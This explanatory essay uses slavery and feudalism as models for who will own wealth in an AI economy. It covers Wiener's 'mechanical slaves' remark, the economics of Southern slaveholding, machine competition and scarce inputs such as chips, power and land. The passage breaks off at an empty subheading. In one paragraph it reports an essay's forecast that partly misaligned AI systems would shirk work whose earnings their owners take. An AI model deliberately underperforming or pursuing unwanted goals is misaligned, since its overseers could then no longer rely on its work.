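# Slavery and feudalism as models for who will own wealth in an AI economy

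## What the comparisons claim and the terms they use

Writers on artificial intelligence often compare an economy in which machines do most of the work with a slave society, such as ancient Athens or the American South before 1865, or with feudal Europe. The comparisons are about ownership. Slaveholders took what enslaved people produced, and feudal landholders took a large part of what peasants grew on their land. If AI systems come to do most work, the owners of those systems, or of the chips and data centres that run them, may end up in a similar position, while people who own none of these may end up like landless workers or serfs. Some writers expect leisure for everybody, while others expect a small owning class and a large dependent one, or doubt that human beings will go on owning much at all.

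### The terms

Capital is anything productive that someone can own, such as a loom or a rack of AI chips, except a free person's labour. Money is a claim on such things and produces nothing by itself. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* carries a note added after publication because many readers had thought "capital" meant only money, not factories and data centres. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the range of work people do.) In slave societies, capital in this sense included human beings. This describes what the law let owners do. The wording is ugly, but leaving enslaved people out of an account of the South's capital would hide where much of the owners' income came from.

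The capital share is the part of a country's income that goes to owners of capital, and the rest is the labour share. If a country earns 100 in a year and pays 60 to workers, its capital share is 40 percent. Rent here means only the income an owner receives beyond the cost of supplying something, because it is scarce or the owner controls access to it. When a city caps the number of taxi licences, a holder can lease one out for far more than the paperwork costs, and the difference is rent.

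Under slavery, people are legally property and their owner takes what their work yields. Aristotle, in *Politics*, called the slave "a living possession". Under serfdom, peasants may not leave an estate and owe its lord labour, produce or fees. In central Europe, for example, a tenant might work a set number of days on the lord's fields in return for a plot. Feudalism here means the medieval order in which lords held land together with legal power over those who worked it, so a lord who collected a peasant's dues might also judge the peasant's disputes in his own court. Unfree labour covers slavery, serfdom and every other system in which workers may not refuse the work or leave, including the forced-labour drafts of colonial Spanish America.

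Capital is a substitute for labour if it can replace workers, and a complement if it makes them more valuable. One machine can be both. A commenter on Language Log's *AI panics*, a post on old warnings about automation, observed that one person with a backhoe can replace twenty with shovels, but that replacing the last person is surprisingly hard. The backhoe is a substitute for the nineteen who lose their jobs and a complement to the operator, who can now move far more earth in an hour. The difference matters for pay because an employer has no reason to pay a worker 11 dollars an hour if a machine can do exactly the same work for 10.

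Full automation is the hypothetical state in which AI and robots can do all work as well as people and more cheaply. A backhoe would drive itself, and other machines would plan the site, repair the backhoe and negotiate the contract. *Dos Capital*, an essay on who would be rich in such a world, treats it as simple arithmetic that if AI systems and robots are perfect substitutes for human labour and multiply without limit, capital's share of income rises to 100%. The essay then asks the harder question of why anyone should assume that humans would still own the capital.

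The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everybody has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If a tenth of households receive half of all income and the other households split the rest equally, the coefficient is 0.4. The coefficient depends on who is counted, which matters a great deal for slave societies. In a society of 60 free people with equal wealth and 40 enslaved people with none, the coefficient is 0.4, but a historian who counts the enslaved people only as property will get 0.

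### From Aristotle's shuttles to Wiener's mechanical slaves

The idea of machines replacing slaves dates back at least to the fourth century BCE, when Aristotle explained why a household has slaves. He divided instruments into living and lifeless ones. For a ship's pilot, the rudder is a lifeless instrument and the look-out man a living one. If the shuttle would weave and the plectrum play the lyre without a hand to guide them, he wrote, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves". Stanford Humanities Center's *Did Greeks Believe Their Robots* points out that such tools would also remove the need for free labour, which readers tend to miss. Aristotle reported that others thought slavery unjust and contrary to nature, but he argued that some people are slaves by nature and was not calling for abolition.

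Equitable Growth's *Glosses on Jo Walton's Plato Fanfic and Robots* quotes a passage in which Karl Marx mocks the hope that machines will free workers. Marx cites Aristotle and then Antipatros, a Greek poet of Cicero's time who welcomed the water-wheel as the liberator of the enslaved women who ground corn. With heavy irony, Marx writes that these ancients failed to understand that machinery is the surest means of lengthening the working day. Aristotle may well be right that a loom that runs itself needs no weaver, but he leaves out who owns the loom, so his claim doesn't show whether the weaver would gain free time or go hungry.

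The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour, whose root means slave. According to the Wordorigins entry *robot / android* (2025), English writers used "robot" for the labour dues of eastern European serfs some eighty years before anyone used it for a machine. John Paget, an English traveller in Hungary, complained in 1839 that a rent set in days of work, without specifying how much work, was "a direct premium on idleness". The Austrian Empire abolished the system after the revolutions of 1848. In 1920 the Czech writer Karel Čapek gave the name to the artificial workers in his play *R.U.R.* He had first called them *labori* but found that too bookish, and his brother Josef suggested *roboti*, according to Science Friday's *The Origin Of The Word 'Robot'* (2011). Čapek's robots do all the work that people would rather avoid, then revolt and kill nearly everyone.

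Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, made the economic version of the comparison. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from his book *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) wrote that automatic machinery gives humanity a collection of mechanical slaves whose work has "most of the economic properties of slave labor", without the demoralizing effects of human cruelty. He also warned about the wages of anyone who competes with the machinery. His best-known sentence, that the automatic machine is "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", comes from *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). Language Log reprints the surrounding passage.

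People often cite the wrong source for that sentence. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by pioneer of cybernetics Norbert Wiener* puts it in the 1948 book, and others credit an article that Wiener drafted for the *New York Times* in 1949 but that the paper never printed. In the excerpts from the draft that the journalist John Markoff published some 64 years later, Wiener predicts that the new machines will leave the routine factory employee "not worth hiring at any price", but he makes no comparison with slavery. He does make one in a private letter from the same year, *Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949). He told Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union, that he had refused to advise a large corporation on automatic control, because labour that competes with slaves must accept slave conditions "whether the slaves are human or mechanical". He suggested that the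 union start producing such machines itself and secure the profits for an organization dedicated to labour. So Wiener, unlike Aristotle, had seen that the result depended on who owned the machines.

Most enthusiasts for automation preferred the comparison with classical Athens. *Automatic Athens* (Kennerly, 2026) traces this comparison through mid-twentieth-century writing on technology. The people it describes hoped that automated systems would do the work of craftsmen and enslaved people, leaving citizens free for creative and communal life.

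### Who stands for whom

Present-day writers cast the parts in four different ways, and each casting comes with its own forecast about ownership.

The oldest comparison puts AI in the place of slaves and its owners in the place of masters. In the optimistic version, citizens enjoy the leisure of Athenians while machines do the work of enslaved people. In an interview excerpt posted by ayjay (2012), *What was the response you received to Race Against the Machine?*, the interviewee, who co-wrote that book on automation, credits the economist Erik Brynjolfsson with the phrase "digital Athens" for this idea. The Adam Smith Institute's *The New Domestic Revolution* likewise welcomes a "new slave economy" of manufactured slaves and expects the gains to spread, as they did with the washing machine, rather than stay with an owning class, as the Roman villa did. This version depends on how many people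 count as citizens, and the Adam Smith Institute's *The new slave economy* estimates that perhaps one Athenian in ten took part in the democracy. The pessimistic version takes the position of a free worker. Gorman (2025), in *Slavery and Artificial Intelligence*, compares firms that adopt AI to the plantation owners who went on using what was in effect slave labour after the Civil War, and kept their profits while jobs for free workers stagnated.

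In the feudal comparison, the unfree workers are people. AI owners are the lords and ordinary people are the serfs, who must pay for access to something they cannot do without. Timcke's *The Enclosure of the Mind* makes the core economic argument in Marxian terms. It argues that AI detaches knowledge from the people who have it and turns it into infrastructure that others can own and draw rent from. The technofeudalism thesis holds that owners of digital platforms already make their money more from rents on access than from profits.

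A more flattering comparison casts humanity as an aristocracy. People own the capital, AI systems do the work, and people live on the proceeds as landed families lived on their tenants' rent. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, a post on AI researcher Beren Millidge's blog, describes this arrangement to argue against it, noting that the landed aristocracy did not keep its position through the Industrial Revolution.

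Finally, some writers regard the AI systems as the wronged party. *AI welfare vs. AI rights* calls their default legal status "functionally equivalent to slavery", because others own them entirely and they can neither choose their work nor hold property. The Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a short version of an academic article, argues that a company will own each human-level AI and everything it produces, and that such an economy will grow more slowly than one in which AI systems can own what they earn. Salib and Goldstein (2026) want the law to give AI systems the private-law rights that corporations already have, such as the rights to make contracts and hold property, mainly to lower the risk of a violent conflict with humans. Not all writers sympathetic to AI systems accept the historical parallel. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of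 how AI models deny having experiences, rejects any analogy with oppressed groups because AI systems, unlike those groups, are rapidly gaining power.

| Masters or lords | Unfree workers | Everyone else | Prediction about ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI owners, as slaveholders | AI systems | Citizens at leisure, or free workers whom slave labour undercuts | Income from machine work goes to whoever owns the machines; the outcome depends on how widely people hold them |
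| AI owners, as lords | Ordinary people, as serfs | Hardly anyone stands outside | Owners keep the models and platforms and collect rent; others pay for access and save little |
| Humanity, as an aristocracy | AI systems, as tenants | Nobody | Humans begin with all the capital and live on it; whether their share lasts is in dispute |
| AI companies, as holders of unfree labour | AI systems, as wronged workers | A public that is poorer because growth is slower | Companies own the AI systems and their output until the law lets AI systems own property |

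These comparisons cannot all be right, because they rest on conflicting factual assumptions. The feudal comparison assumes that most people own little productive capital, while the aristocratic one treats humanity as a single owner and so leaves out people who own no shares. The optimistic version of the slaveholder comparison assumes that machines want nothing, while the comparison of AI systems to wronged workers assumes that they have goals of their own.

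### Testing a comparison by its conditions

A historical comparison is more useful when it takes one mechanism at a time, names the conditions that made it work, and asks whether AI meets them. A resemblance between two societies does not show that wealth will end up in the same hands. In Beren's account of farm rents, for example, feudal landowners could take nearly the whole surplus of their tenants because everybody needed land to live, yields were steady enough that a landowner knew what a tenant could pay, and tenants had almost nothing except land in which to invest savings. For a company that sells access to an AI model, evidence can show whether customers can go to a rival, how much the company knows about what each of them could pay, and whether they can build up wealth somewhere else. If one condition fails, the company may still collect some rent, but the historical case no longer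 supports the expectation that it will collect nearly everything.

The historical claims also have weak points. Beren gives no figures for landowners' "almost perfect" capture of their tenants' surplus, and later writes that landowners competed with one another and were never a monopoly, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

The Windfall Trust essay argues that unfree workers have little reason to work hard when the owner takes the result, which was also Paget's complaint about the Hungarian labour rent. The essay expects AI systems to shirk for the same reason. This argument applies to AI only if an AI system has aims that its earnings could serve. The essay meets this condition by defining AGI as partly misaligned, meaning that it sometimes pursues goals people do not want. A reader who expects obedient systems can accept all of the history and still reject the forecast.

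### The objection to calling machines slaves

Several scholars object to the comparison on moral grounds. Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, argue that a slave is a human being whom others use as an instrument, and that we recognise such treatment by comparing it to how we use machines. They say that listing enslaved people alongside robots therefore does nothing for the robots and "dehumanizes the actual humans in the list". They also draw on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving electric shocks to a man who was actually an unharmed actor. Some volunteers went home fearing that they had killed him. Birhane and van Dijk suggest that a person who treats a robot as a slave similarly takes on the role of a slave owner, even though the robot does not suffer.

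Part of their paper responds to "Robots Should Be Slaves", a chapter by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. Bryson meant that manufacturers will own whatever they make, so they should never make a machine to which anyone would owe moral consideration. In *Clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) wrote that she had stopped using the slogan in her talks. She had assumed everyone agrees that humans cannot be slaves, but had come to see that "you cannot use the term 'slave' without invoking its human history".

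That history includes the machines themselves. Johnson (2016), in *Energy Slaves*, recounts how the electrical company Westinghouse unveiled a robot in the form of a Black man at an industry convention in San Francisco in 1930, and how journalists gave it a racist nickname. *Beyond the Command* (2021), a feminist study of social robots, argues that designing machines to be totally subservient makes master-slave relations look legitimate today. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) contends that concern for speculative future machines draws attention away from documented harms that algorithms do to people now. Resilience's *The Age of Oil* discusses the related habit of calling fossil fuels "energy slaves" and points out that oil and coal feel nothing.

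Most of this criticism addresses robot rights, robot design or the choice of words. It makes a strong case against calling a machine a slave, but a weaker one against the narrow claim that income from machines could flow to owners much as income from enslaved people did. When Wiener wrote of an "economic equivalent", he set aside any feelings the machine might have. He meant that the machine is equivalent to slave labor for an employer and for the free worker who competes with it, not for the enslaved person. The comparison implies nothing about what enslaved people endured or whether machines endure anything.

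Cruelty was part of how slavery made a profit, and the comparison doesn't imply otherwise. Enslaved people resisted, worked slowly and ran away, and owners paid for overseers and patrols to stop them. The owner of a machine that has no wish to leave doesn't have those costs. An economist who leaves out the violence therefore gets the slaveholder's costs wrong and misses one of the main differences between owning people and owning machines.

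## How slavery turned labour into property, and how copyable machine labour differs

Slave law in the American South turned one person's ability to work into another person's property. The owner could put the person to work, hire them out, sell them or leave them to an heir. Economic historians have measured most of the steps by which this produced an income, and their estimates help show which steps would carry over to machines.

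### From a year's work to a price

Suppose an enslaved field worker adds 120 dollars' worth of cotton to a plantation's crop in one year, and the owner spends 20 dollars on the worker's food, clothing and shelter and keeps the other 100. Economists call the 120 dollars the worker's marginal product, the value of what one more worker adds. A free worker with several possible employers could have bargained for most of it, but an enslaved worker could not. The proportions are roughly realistic, since Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025), in *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, estimate that owners took about 82 percent of the marginal product. They also point out that owners made people work harder than they would have chosen and decided where they lived and what job they did, so the missing wage was only part of the loss.

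An owner could collect this income without a plantation. Chiswick and Robinson (2025), in *An Analysis of Slaveholders According to the 1850 Census*, describe an active rental market, with about 7.5 percent of the enslaved workforce on hire at any one time. The hirer fed and housed the worker and paid the owner an annual fee, which was income from property in the same sense as the rent on a house.

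A buyer paid for more than one year's work. The title covered every year the person would live, so the buyer had to decide what the whole stream of income was worth on the day of the sale. Money that arrives later is worth less, because someone who can lend at 10 percent needs only 90.91 dollars today to have 100 in a year's time. On that reckoning, the 100 from the first year is worth 90.91 today, the 100 from the second year 82.64, and the 100 from the twentieth year only 14.86. Over twenty years the total comes to about 851 dollars. In symbols:

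P = Σ (MP − m) / (1 + r)^t

P is the price, MP is the worker's marginal product in a year, m is the year's upkeep, r is the interest rate and t is the number of years from now. Σ means the buyer adds up the results for all the years.

Competition between buyers kept prices near this level. At 700 dollars, the worker in the example would have returned a little over 13 percent a year, so anyone who could borrow at 10 percent would have offered more. At 851 dollars, the return only matches the 10 percent borrowing rate. In the first year, about 85 of the owner's 100 dollars is interest on the price, and the other 15 goes towards recovering the price before the income ends.

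Actual prices followed this logic. Fogel and Engerman's *Time on the Cross* (1974) traces prices by age using probate records, which list dead people's property. The price of a man peaked at 27, eight years before his yearly earnings did, because each year left a buyer with fewer years of work to own. Children cost their owners more than they produced until about the age of nine, yet even a newborn had a price. Williamson and Cain's *Measuring Slavery in 2016 Dollars* reports that a blacksmith cost 55 percent more than average and that a person known to have run away cost 60 percent less, so buyers took into account that the people they bought had wills of their own.

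A woman's price also included the value of the children she might have, since the law made a child the property of the mother's owner. According to Fogel and Engerman, from 1810 on the price of a newborn clearly exceeded the costs of the pregnancy, so the owner gained an asset at birth. They call the value of that asset a "birthright", though it went to the owner and not the child.

The formula above assumes that everybody lives for the same number of years. The economist Robert Evans pointed out that this makes the investment look better than it is. If half the workers in the example die after ten years and half live for thirty, the average is still twenty, but a worker of unknown lifespan is worth about 779 instead of 851. The income lost to early deaths would have come sooner than the extra income from long lives, so it counts for more.

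### Testing the formula on the South

An economist can test the formula by solving it for r, the rate of return, using the price that buyers actually paid, the yearly yield and the length of working life. If r is close to the return on other investments, the income alone explains the price. If it is far lower, buyers were paying partly for something else, such as social standing.

For decades many historians believed that slaveholding was no longer profitable by the 1850s. Their main authority was Ulrich Bonnell Phillips, whom Sutch (2018), in *The Economics of African American Slavery*, describes as a racist and an apologist for slavery. Phillips observed that the price of enslaved people had risen much faster than the price of cotton, and concluded that owners must be losing money. His conclusion holds only if output per worker stayed the same, but it grew. Fogel and Engerman cite an estimate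 that cotton output per worker rose by about 0.8 percent a year between 1800 and 1840, and a worker who picks more cotton is worth more to an owner at any given cotton price.

Alfred Conrad and John Meyer published the first proper calculation of the return on slaveholding in 1958. They used figures on prices, cotton yields, land and upkeep to work out the return in a dozen plausible cases. According to Sutch, they found a return on enslaved men of 4.5 to 6.5 percent in the typical case and over 10 percent on the best land along the Mississippi. The return on women, whose children they counted as part of the yield, was 7 to 8 percent. Other American investments of the time paid 6 to 8 percent or less, so Conrad and Meyer concluded that slaveholding paid about as well as the alternatives.

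The economic historian Noel Butlin showed that Conrad and Meyer had assumed that far too many enslaved children survived. So many died young that an average woman probably had fewer than five children who reached eighteen. Butlin's corrections cut the estimated return on enslaved women to 4.5 percent. Edward Saraydar put the return on men at no more than 1.5 percent, though Sutch reports that later work rejected this estimate.

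Evans avoided most of these disputes by using hire prices, of which he collected some 6,600 from between 1830 and 1860. Since the hirer covered food, clothing and shelter, the fee measures output minus upkeep, so there is no need to estimate yields per acre. In the Lower South in the early 1840s, a year's hire averaged $143 and the purchase price $722, or about five years' hire. By the late 1850s the hire was $196.50 and the price $1,658, more than eight years' hire. Evans calculated returns of between 9.5 and 18.5 percent, depending on the period and region. The highest figures come from the depressed early 1840s, when buyers were pessimistic and prices low. Butlin objected that too many of the contracts came from a few urban firms, and that Evans had left out brokers' fees and the weeks when a worker had no hirer. Fogel and Engerman corrected for these problems and arrived at about 10 percent.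 Sutch's best guess for the South as a whole is lower, between 6 and 8 percent.

The difference between a 7 percent and a 10 percent return matters for the history of the South, but much less for the comparison with AI. All sides in the debate accepted that some normal return was close to inevitable. If cotton growing had become less profitable, the prices of land and enslaved people would have fallen until owning them was profitable again, and Conrad and Meyer called profitability "more or less guaranteed" where markets worked. We can therefore learn almost nothing from a normal rate of return about how much owners took from the people they held, because it measures what a buyer earned after paying someone else for the right to own them.

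Most of the gain went to people who already owned enslaved workers when prices rose. If demand for cotton lifts the net yield in the example from 100 to 150 dollars, the price rises from 851 to 1,277, and whoever owns the worker on that day is 426 dollars richer. The next buyer pays 1,277 and earns 10 percent, the same as before. Shares in an AI company work the same way. Once the price reflects the profits that investors expect, a late buyer can expect only an ordinary return, however much the machines produce.

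Even the ordinary return depended on the law. A person whom a planter bought in 1850 as a twenty-year asset was free by 1865. Fogel and Engerman note that everyone who acquired or held enslaved people of the usual age in the last two decades before the war suffered a capital loss. Their calculations, like those of Conrad and Meyer and of Evans, estimate what a buyer could reasonably expect to earn, not what buyers actually earned.

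### How much wealth this was, and who held it

In 1860 there were nearly four million enslaved people in the United States. Williamson and Cain put their average price at about 800 dollars, which makes their total value a little over 3 billion dollars. The economist Jeffrey Hummel, in an exchange on Econlib, gives a range of 2.7 to 3.7 billion. Williamson and Cain use an estimate that enslaved people accounted for 15.9 percent of all the wealth in the country. They calculate that an equally large sum relative to the 2016 economy would have been close to 13 trillion dollars.

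The proportion was much higher in the South. The average free man there had an estate worth 3,978 dollars, against 2,040 in the North, and Williamson and Cain report that the Southern figure included two enslaved people on average. At 800 dollars each, they made up 40 percent of the estate's value. The Washington Post's *White Southerners' Wealth After the Civil War* puts the share at almost half for the Confederacy alone, which is consistent with this estimate because the slave states that stayed in the Union had proportionally fewer enslaved people. Most economic historians think that 1860 prices were unusually high, so all these shares are probably somewhat higher than they would have been at more typical prices.

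Figures for how common slaveholding was differ mostly because they count different things. Over 80 percent of free men in the South owned no enslaved people. But one slaveholder often headed a household of several free people who lived off the same income, so a count of households gives a higher figure. Using complete census records, Hacker, Huynh and colleagues (2024) find in *IPUMS Full Count Datasets of Slaves and Slaveholders in the United States* that about three in ten Southern households held enslaved people. Hummel puts the share at about a quarter of white households. Chiswick and Robinson find that 26.6 percent of free Southerners lived with a slaveholder in 1850, and in five states the figure was over a third. Hacker and colleagues also find that 31.8 percent of white men aged 50 to 74 held enslaved people in 1860, so many young men who owned nobody could expect to become slaveholders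 later.

The distribution among the owners was very unequal. The figures below are from Williamson and Cain, who took them from the economic historian Lee Soltow's study of the 1860 census.

| Number of people held | Slaveholders | Share of free men | Total estate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.7% | – |
| 1 to 4 | 187,336 | 9.4% | $3,670 |
| 5 to 9 | 89,556 | 4.5% | $8,800 |
| 10 to 49 | 97,333 | 4.9% | $17,200 |
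| 50 to 99 | 8,367 | 0.4% | $72,000 |
| 100 to 499 | 2,278 | 0.1% | $160,000 |
| 500 or more | 14 | under 0.001% | about $957,000 |

By these counts, nearly half of all slaveholders had fewer than five people each, and together they held at most 19 percent of the enslaved population. The 10,659 who held fifty or more were under 3 percent of slaveholders but held at least 16 percent of the enslaved population. Chiswick and Robinson find that fewer than one enslaved person in ten lived in a holding of more than a hundred in 1850, so the largest plantations were less dominant than their reputation suggests. The largest planters were about as rich as the leading Northern merchants and industrialists.

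The richest tenth of Southerners had 75 percent of the region's wealth, against 68 percent for the richest tenth in the North. The gap is smaller than one might expect, partly because these figures count the enslaved third of Southerners only as other people's property. Counting them as people with almost no wealth would make the Southern distribution look far more unequal.

Ownership may also have been narrowing before the war. Hacker and colleagues find that 25.6 percent of white men in their early forties held enslaved people in 1850 and 20.2 percent in 1860, but they warn that the census instructions changed between the two counts, so the decline is uncertain. Rising prices could plausibly have shut out new buyers. The average price of an enslaved person doubled over the decade, from 400 to 800 dollars, and even in 1850 one enslaved person cost about as much as an average house.

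### Why the gain stayed with the owners

When demand for something rises, producers usually make more of it, and the price falls back towards the cost of production. Slaveholders avoided this fall in price for decades because nobody could quickly increase the number of enslaved workers.

Fogel and Engerman explain that employers who need more free workers can raise wages, which draws in young people from school, women who had been working at home and immigrants. Slave owners could not expand the workforce in these ways. They already put children to work as soon as the children were able, enslaved women had no choice about field work, and from 1808 a federal ban ended legal imports of enslaved people from Africa. In the short run, the number of enslaved workers was the number of enslaved people old enough to work, so any increase in demand only raised their price.

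In the long run the population could grow, because enslaved people had children. The model Fogel and Engerman use describes the owners' accounts, not the families, and treats raising these children as production with a cost, mostly food and clothing. In the model, the long-run price of an enslaved person would settle at the cost of raising a child to working age. Fogel and Engerman call any excess over that cost a "capitalized rent". It differs from other rent only in that an owner who sells receives all the future years of it at once.

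If demand had stood still, that rent would have shrunk as each new generation reached working age. But a newborn took some eighteen years to become a full field worker, and demand grew in the meantime. British mills needed more cotton, and planters were moving west to better soil and switching to better varieties of the plant. Between 1850 and 1860 the enslaved population rose by more than a fifth, from 3.2 to 3.9 million, yet the average price of an enslaved person doubled. Williamson and Cain find that the price almost tripled between 1843 and the Civil War.

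The import ban therefore protected the wealth of existing owners, whatever the reasons of those who voted for it. How much it protected depends on how far prices would have fallen if more workers had arrived. Fogel and Engerman cite an estimate by the economist Claudia Goldin that the price would have had to fall by about 10 percent for planters to take on 1 percent more workers. If so, a workforce 5 percent larger would have cut the price by nearly 40 percent. That figure is extreme, and Fogel and Engerman also tried values under which the same increase would have lowered the price by only about 5 percent, so the ban's value to owners is hard to estimate.

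The domestic slave market did nothing to relieve the shortage for the South as a whole, because it only moved people from the worn-out lands of the Atlantic states to the cotton states, where their work earned owners more. In New Orleans alone, sellers sold 135,000 people between 1804 and 1862. Owners in the older states profited from the cotton boom by selling people away from their homes, with no regard for their families.

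Slave owners competed with one another to sell cotton, so some of the gains from forced labour went to their customers. Hummel reports Fogel and Engerman's estimates for 1850 of the effects of making people work harder and longer than free workers would. Planters gained about $10 million that year from the extra work, buyers of cotton and other crops gained $14 million from lower prices, and the enslaved workers lost $84 million. The planters' income came mainly from the scarcity of the workers and their inability to demand a wage, rather than from the extra work.

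### What changes when a competitor can build the worker

Suppose a machine does the same work as the enslaved person in the example. It costs only 300 to build, lasts twenty years and yields 100 a year after running costs, so the owner of the first one earns about 33 percent a year on the money. If the law prevented anyone from building a second, the machine would sell for 851 and its owner would be in the same position as a slaveholder after 1808.

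But other firms can spend 300 and earn the same. They will keep adding machines as long as a machine earns more than the money would earn elsewhere. Each addition lowers the value of the work, because users assign machines to the most valuable tasks first. Building stops being worthwhile when a machine earns about 35 a year, just enough to recover the 300 over twenty years with a 10 percent return (300 divided by 8.51, the present value of 1 dollar a year for twenty years at 10 percent).

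So the machine's owner receives 35 a year where the slaveholder received 100. If running costs are 20 a year, users who used to pay 120 for this work now pay 55 and keep the other 65. The machine's owner does no better or worse than any other investor.

This requires that anybody with 300 can build a machine, that nobody may stop the new owners from selling its work, and that the parts stay available at about the same price however many machines people build. Slavery failed the first condition almost completely, because nobody could raise a worker to adulthood in less than eighteen years, whatever they spent, and the law forbade bringing one in from abroad.

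Machine owners do not need overseers or patrols, but under competition they do not keep that saving either. Their rivals save the same costs, so the saving passes to users along with the other gains.

Progress in building machines hurts existing owners. Suppose that five years after the purchase, a new machine costs 150 instead of 300. The competitive yield falls from 35 to about 18, and the person who paid 300 will recover only 217 of it in present value. A careful buyer would anticipate this and demand more than 35 in the early years. In the 1850s, by contrast, the market value of the people slaveholders held rose year after year. An owner of AI equipment needs the shortage to last longer than the equipment stays up to date.

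AI software differs even more from the example. A trained model is a file of numbers that is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy, while the chips and electricity that run it cost money for every additional task. If several companies offered equally good models, competition would push the price of the work down to the cost of running them, leaving nothing to pay for training. A company that expects to earn back its training costs is therefore counting on some barrier that keeps rivals from selling an equally good model.

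### Which inputs could stay scarce

The 65 can go to the seller of a scarce part instead of to users. Suppose every machine needs a special chip and the supply of chips is limited. Once the chips run out, firms can't add machines, so the work keeps its high value and each machine still yields 100 a year. A firm would then pay up to 551 above cost for the chip, raising the total cost of the machine from 300 to 851. At that price the machine's owner earns 10 percent, just like someone who bought an enslaved worker at the full market price, and the extra 551 goes to the chip's seller.

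When machines need several inputs in fixed proportions, the rent tends to go to the owners of the input in shortest supply. If there are enough chips for 1.2 million machines but only enough electricity for a million, chip makers compete for the available power and the owners of power stations take the 551. A few more power stations can shift the rent back to the chip makers. An investor who correctly predicts that AI will produce enormous rents can therefore still invest in the wrong input.

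Even a temporary shortage of machines is worth a good deal to their owners. The table uses the machine and interest rate from the example, with an assumed yield of 100 a year during the shortage and 35 a year afterwards.

| Length of shortage | Value of a machine today | Amount above the 300 it cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 0 |
| 1 year | 359 | 59 |
| 3 years | 461 | 161 |
| 5 years | 545 | 245 |
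| 10 years | 698 | 398 |
| 20 years | 851 | 551 |

A five-year shortage is worth 45 percent as much to the owner of the scarce input as a permanent one, because earlier income is worth more. Even if chip shortages always end, people may underestimate how much the owners make in the meantime.

Producers can make more chips in time, and a new chip factory takes years to build rather than a generation. The shortage could still last longer than the construction time if demand keeps growing faster than supply. In the 1850s, the number of enslaved people grew substantially, but their prices rose anyway because demand grew faster.

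Electricity is similar in that people can build more power stations. But a data centre needs power in a particular place, and often needs a public authority's permission to connect. Where officials are slow to grant permission, whoever already has a connection can charge for it, like the holder of a taxi licence. This scarcity is largely political, because it can end with one decision or last for decades.

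Owning land could matter much more under full automation than it seems to at first. Data centres take up little land and can go almost anywhere with power and a network connection, so the owner of one site has many competitors. But if machines could build chip factories, power stations and more machines, the price of anything that can be built would fall towards its cost. Machines could not make more land or minerals, so these would still earn rent, and that rent could become a larger share of income the longer automation went on. Full automation is hypothetical, and the strength of this argument depends on how much land and material the machines would need.

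The scarcity of a proprietary model is closer to the scarcity that the import ban created for slaveholders, because it comes from a rule and not from any difficulty in making copies. The model stays scarce as long as the owner's secrecy, contracts or copyright hold and nobody trains an equal. Even before then, weaker rivals limit what the owner can charge. If the best model does work worth 120 and a free one does work worth 100, no customer will pay more than 20 for the best. The owner's income therefore depends on the size of the lead over rivals, and a small lead brings in little even if the work as a whole is very valuable.

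An economist can find out which of these inputs earns economic rent by comparing the price of a chip or a power connection with the cost of supplying one more, as Fogel and Engerman compared the price of an enslaved eighteen-year-old with the cost of raising one. Evans's method suits chips especially well, because cloud companies rent them out by the hour as Southern slaveholders rented out people by the year. If rental income stays for years far above what a new chip would need to earn to cover its cost, chip owners are collecting economic rent. If it fell to cost within a few years, that sort of chip would be closer to the 300-dollar machine.

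### The washing machine and the Roman villa

The optimistic forecast depends on this kind of competition. In the Adam Smith Institute essay on manufactured slaves, Madsen Pirie argues that a firm that automates cannot keep its savings, because a rival will automate too and undercut it. His example is the washing machine, which took over work that could take women most of a day. Manufacturers competed until nearly every household could afford one. The essay also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators typically keep only two or three percent of the value they create.

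This is right about the 300-dollar machine. When copies are cheap and anyone can enter the market, the builder earns an ordinary return and users get the rest of the gains. The washing machine went further than the example, because most of its users came to own one. A family that washes its clothes in its own machine gets the whole benefit without selling anything.

The Nordhaus figure doesn't fully support Pirie's argument, though, because it measures only what innovators keep. The 551 in the chip example goes to the owner of a scarce input, who may have invented nothing. AI companies could keep two percent of the value they create while landowners or chip makers keep thirty. Pirie sees no special reason why AI should break the pattern, but the pattern held for washing machines partly because steel, motors and household electricity were not in permanently short supply.

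The Roman villa, Pirie's contrasting case, differs from the washing machine on these points. Its owner's income came from land and enslaved people, and a rival could not produce more of either for a fraction of the price. AI may well fall between the two. If the machines are cheap but some input stays scarce, many households could own a capable robot and still pay much of what it earns to whoever controls the power, land or model it needs.

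Even where competition works as Pirie expects, it benefits people by lowering prices. Households with a steady income gain straight away, but a worker whose job the machine now does for 55 has less money to spend on the cheaper goods.

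## What happened to free workers who competed with enslaved labour

When competition cuts the price of a year's work from 120 dollars to 55, as it did with the 300-dollar machine, a free worker who does the same job can no longer charge more than 55. Wiener had this worker in mind when he wrote that labour in competition with slave labour "must accept the economic conditions of slave labor". He called "competition" the key word of his claim, since a machine threatens the pay only of people whose work it can do.

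### A ceiling on wages

Restated as a rule about prices, Wiener's claim is that a person's hourly wage cannot exceed the cost of the machine time needed to do the same work. Suppose a machine costs $2 an hour to use and takes 1.5 hours to do what a person does in one. An employer can get that work from the machine for $3, so nobody will pay the person more. If engineers double the machine's speed, it does the same work in 0.75 hours, and the most the person can earn falls to $1.50 an hour.

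The rule holds only if the machine does the work equally well, employers can buy as many machine-hours as they want at that price, and no law or custom reserves the job for people. Welding shows how much the first condition matters. A reader's comment on the Language Log post from 2016 quotes Boston Consulting Group estimates that a robot welder cost about 8 dollars an hour and a human welder about 25. Human welders could not have gone on earning 25 dollars if robots could have done every weld, so presumably they kept the welds that robots could not do.

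Wiener misjudged this condition. In 1950 he expected the new machines to become established within ten to twenty years, and predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". Factories did install robots, but recognising and handling objects was much harder to automate than he had assumed, so the ceiling applied to far fewer jobs.

### What the employer paid and what the worker received

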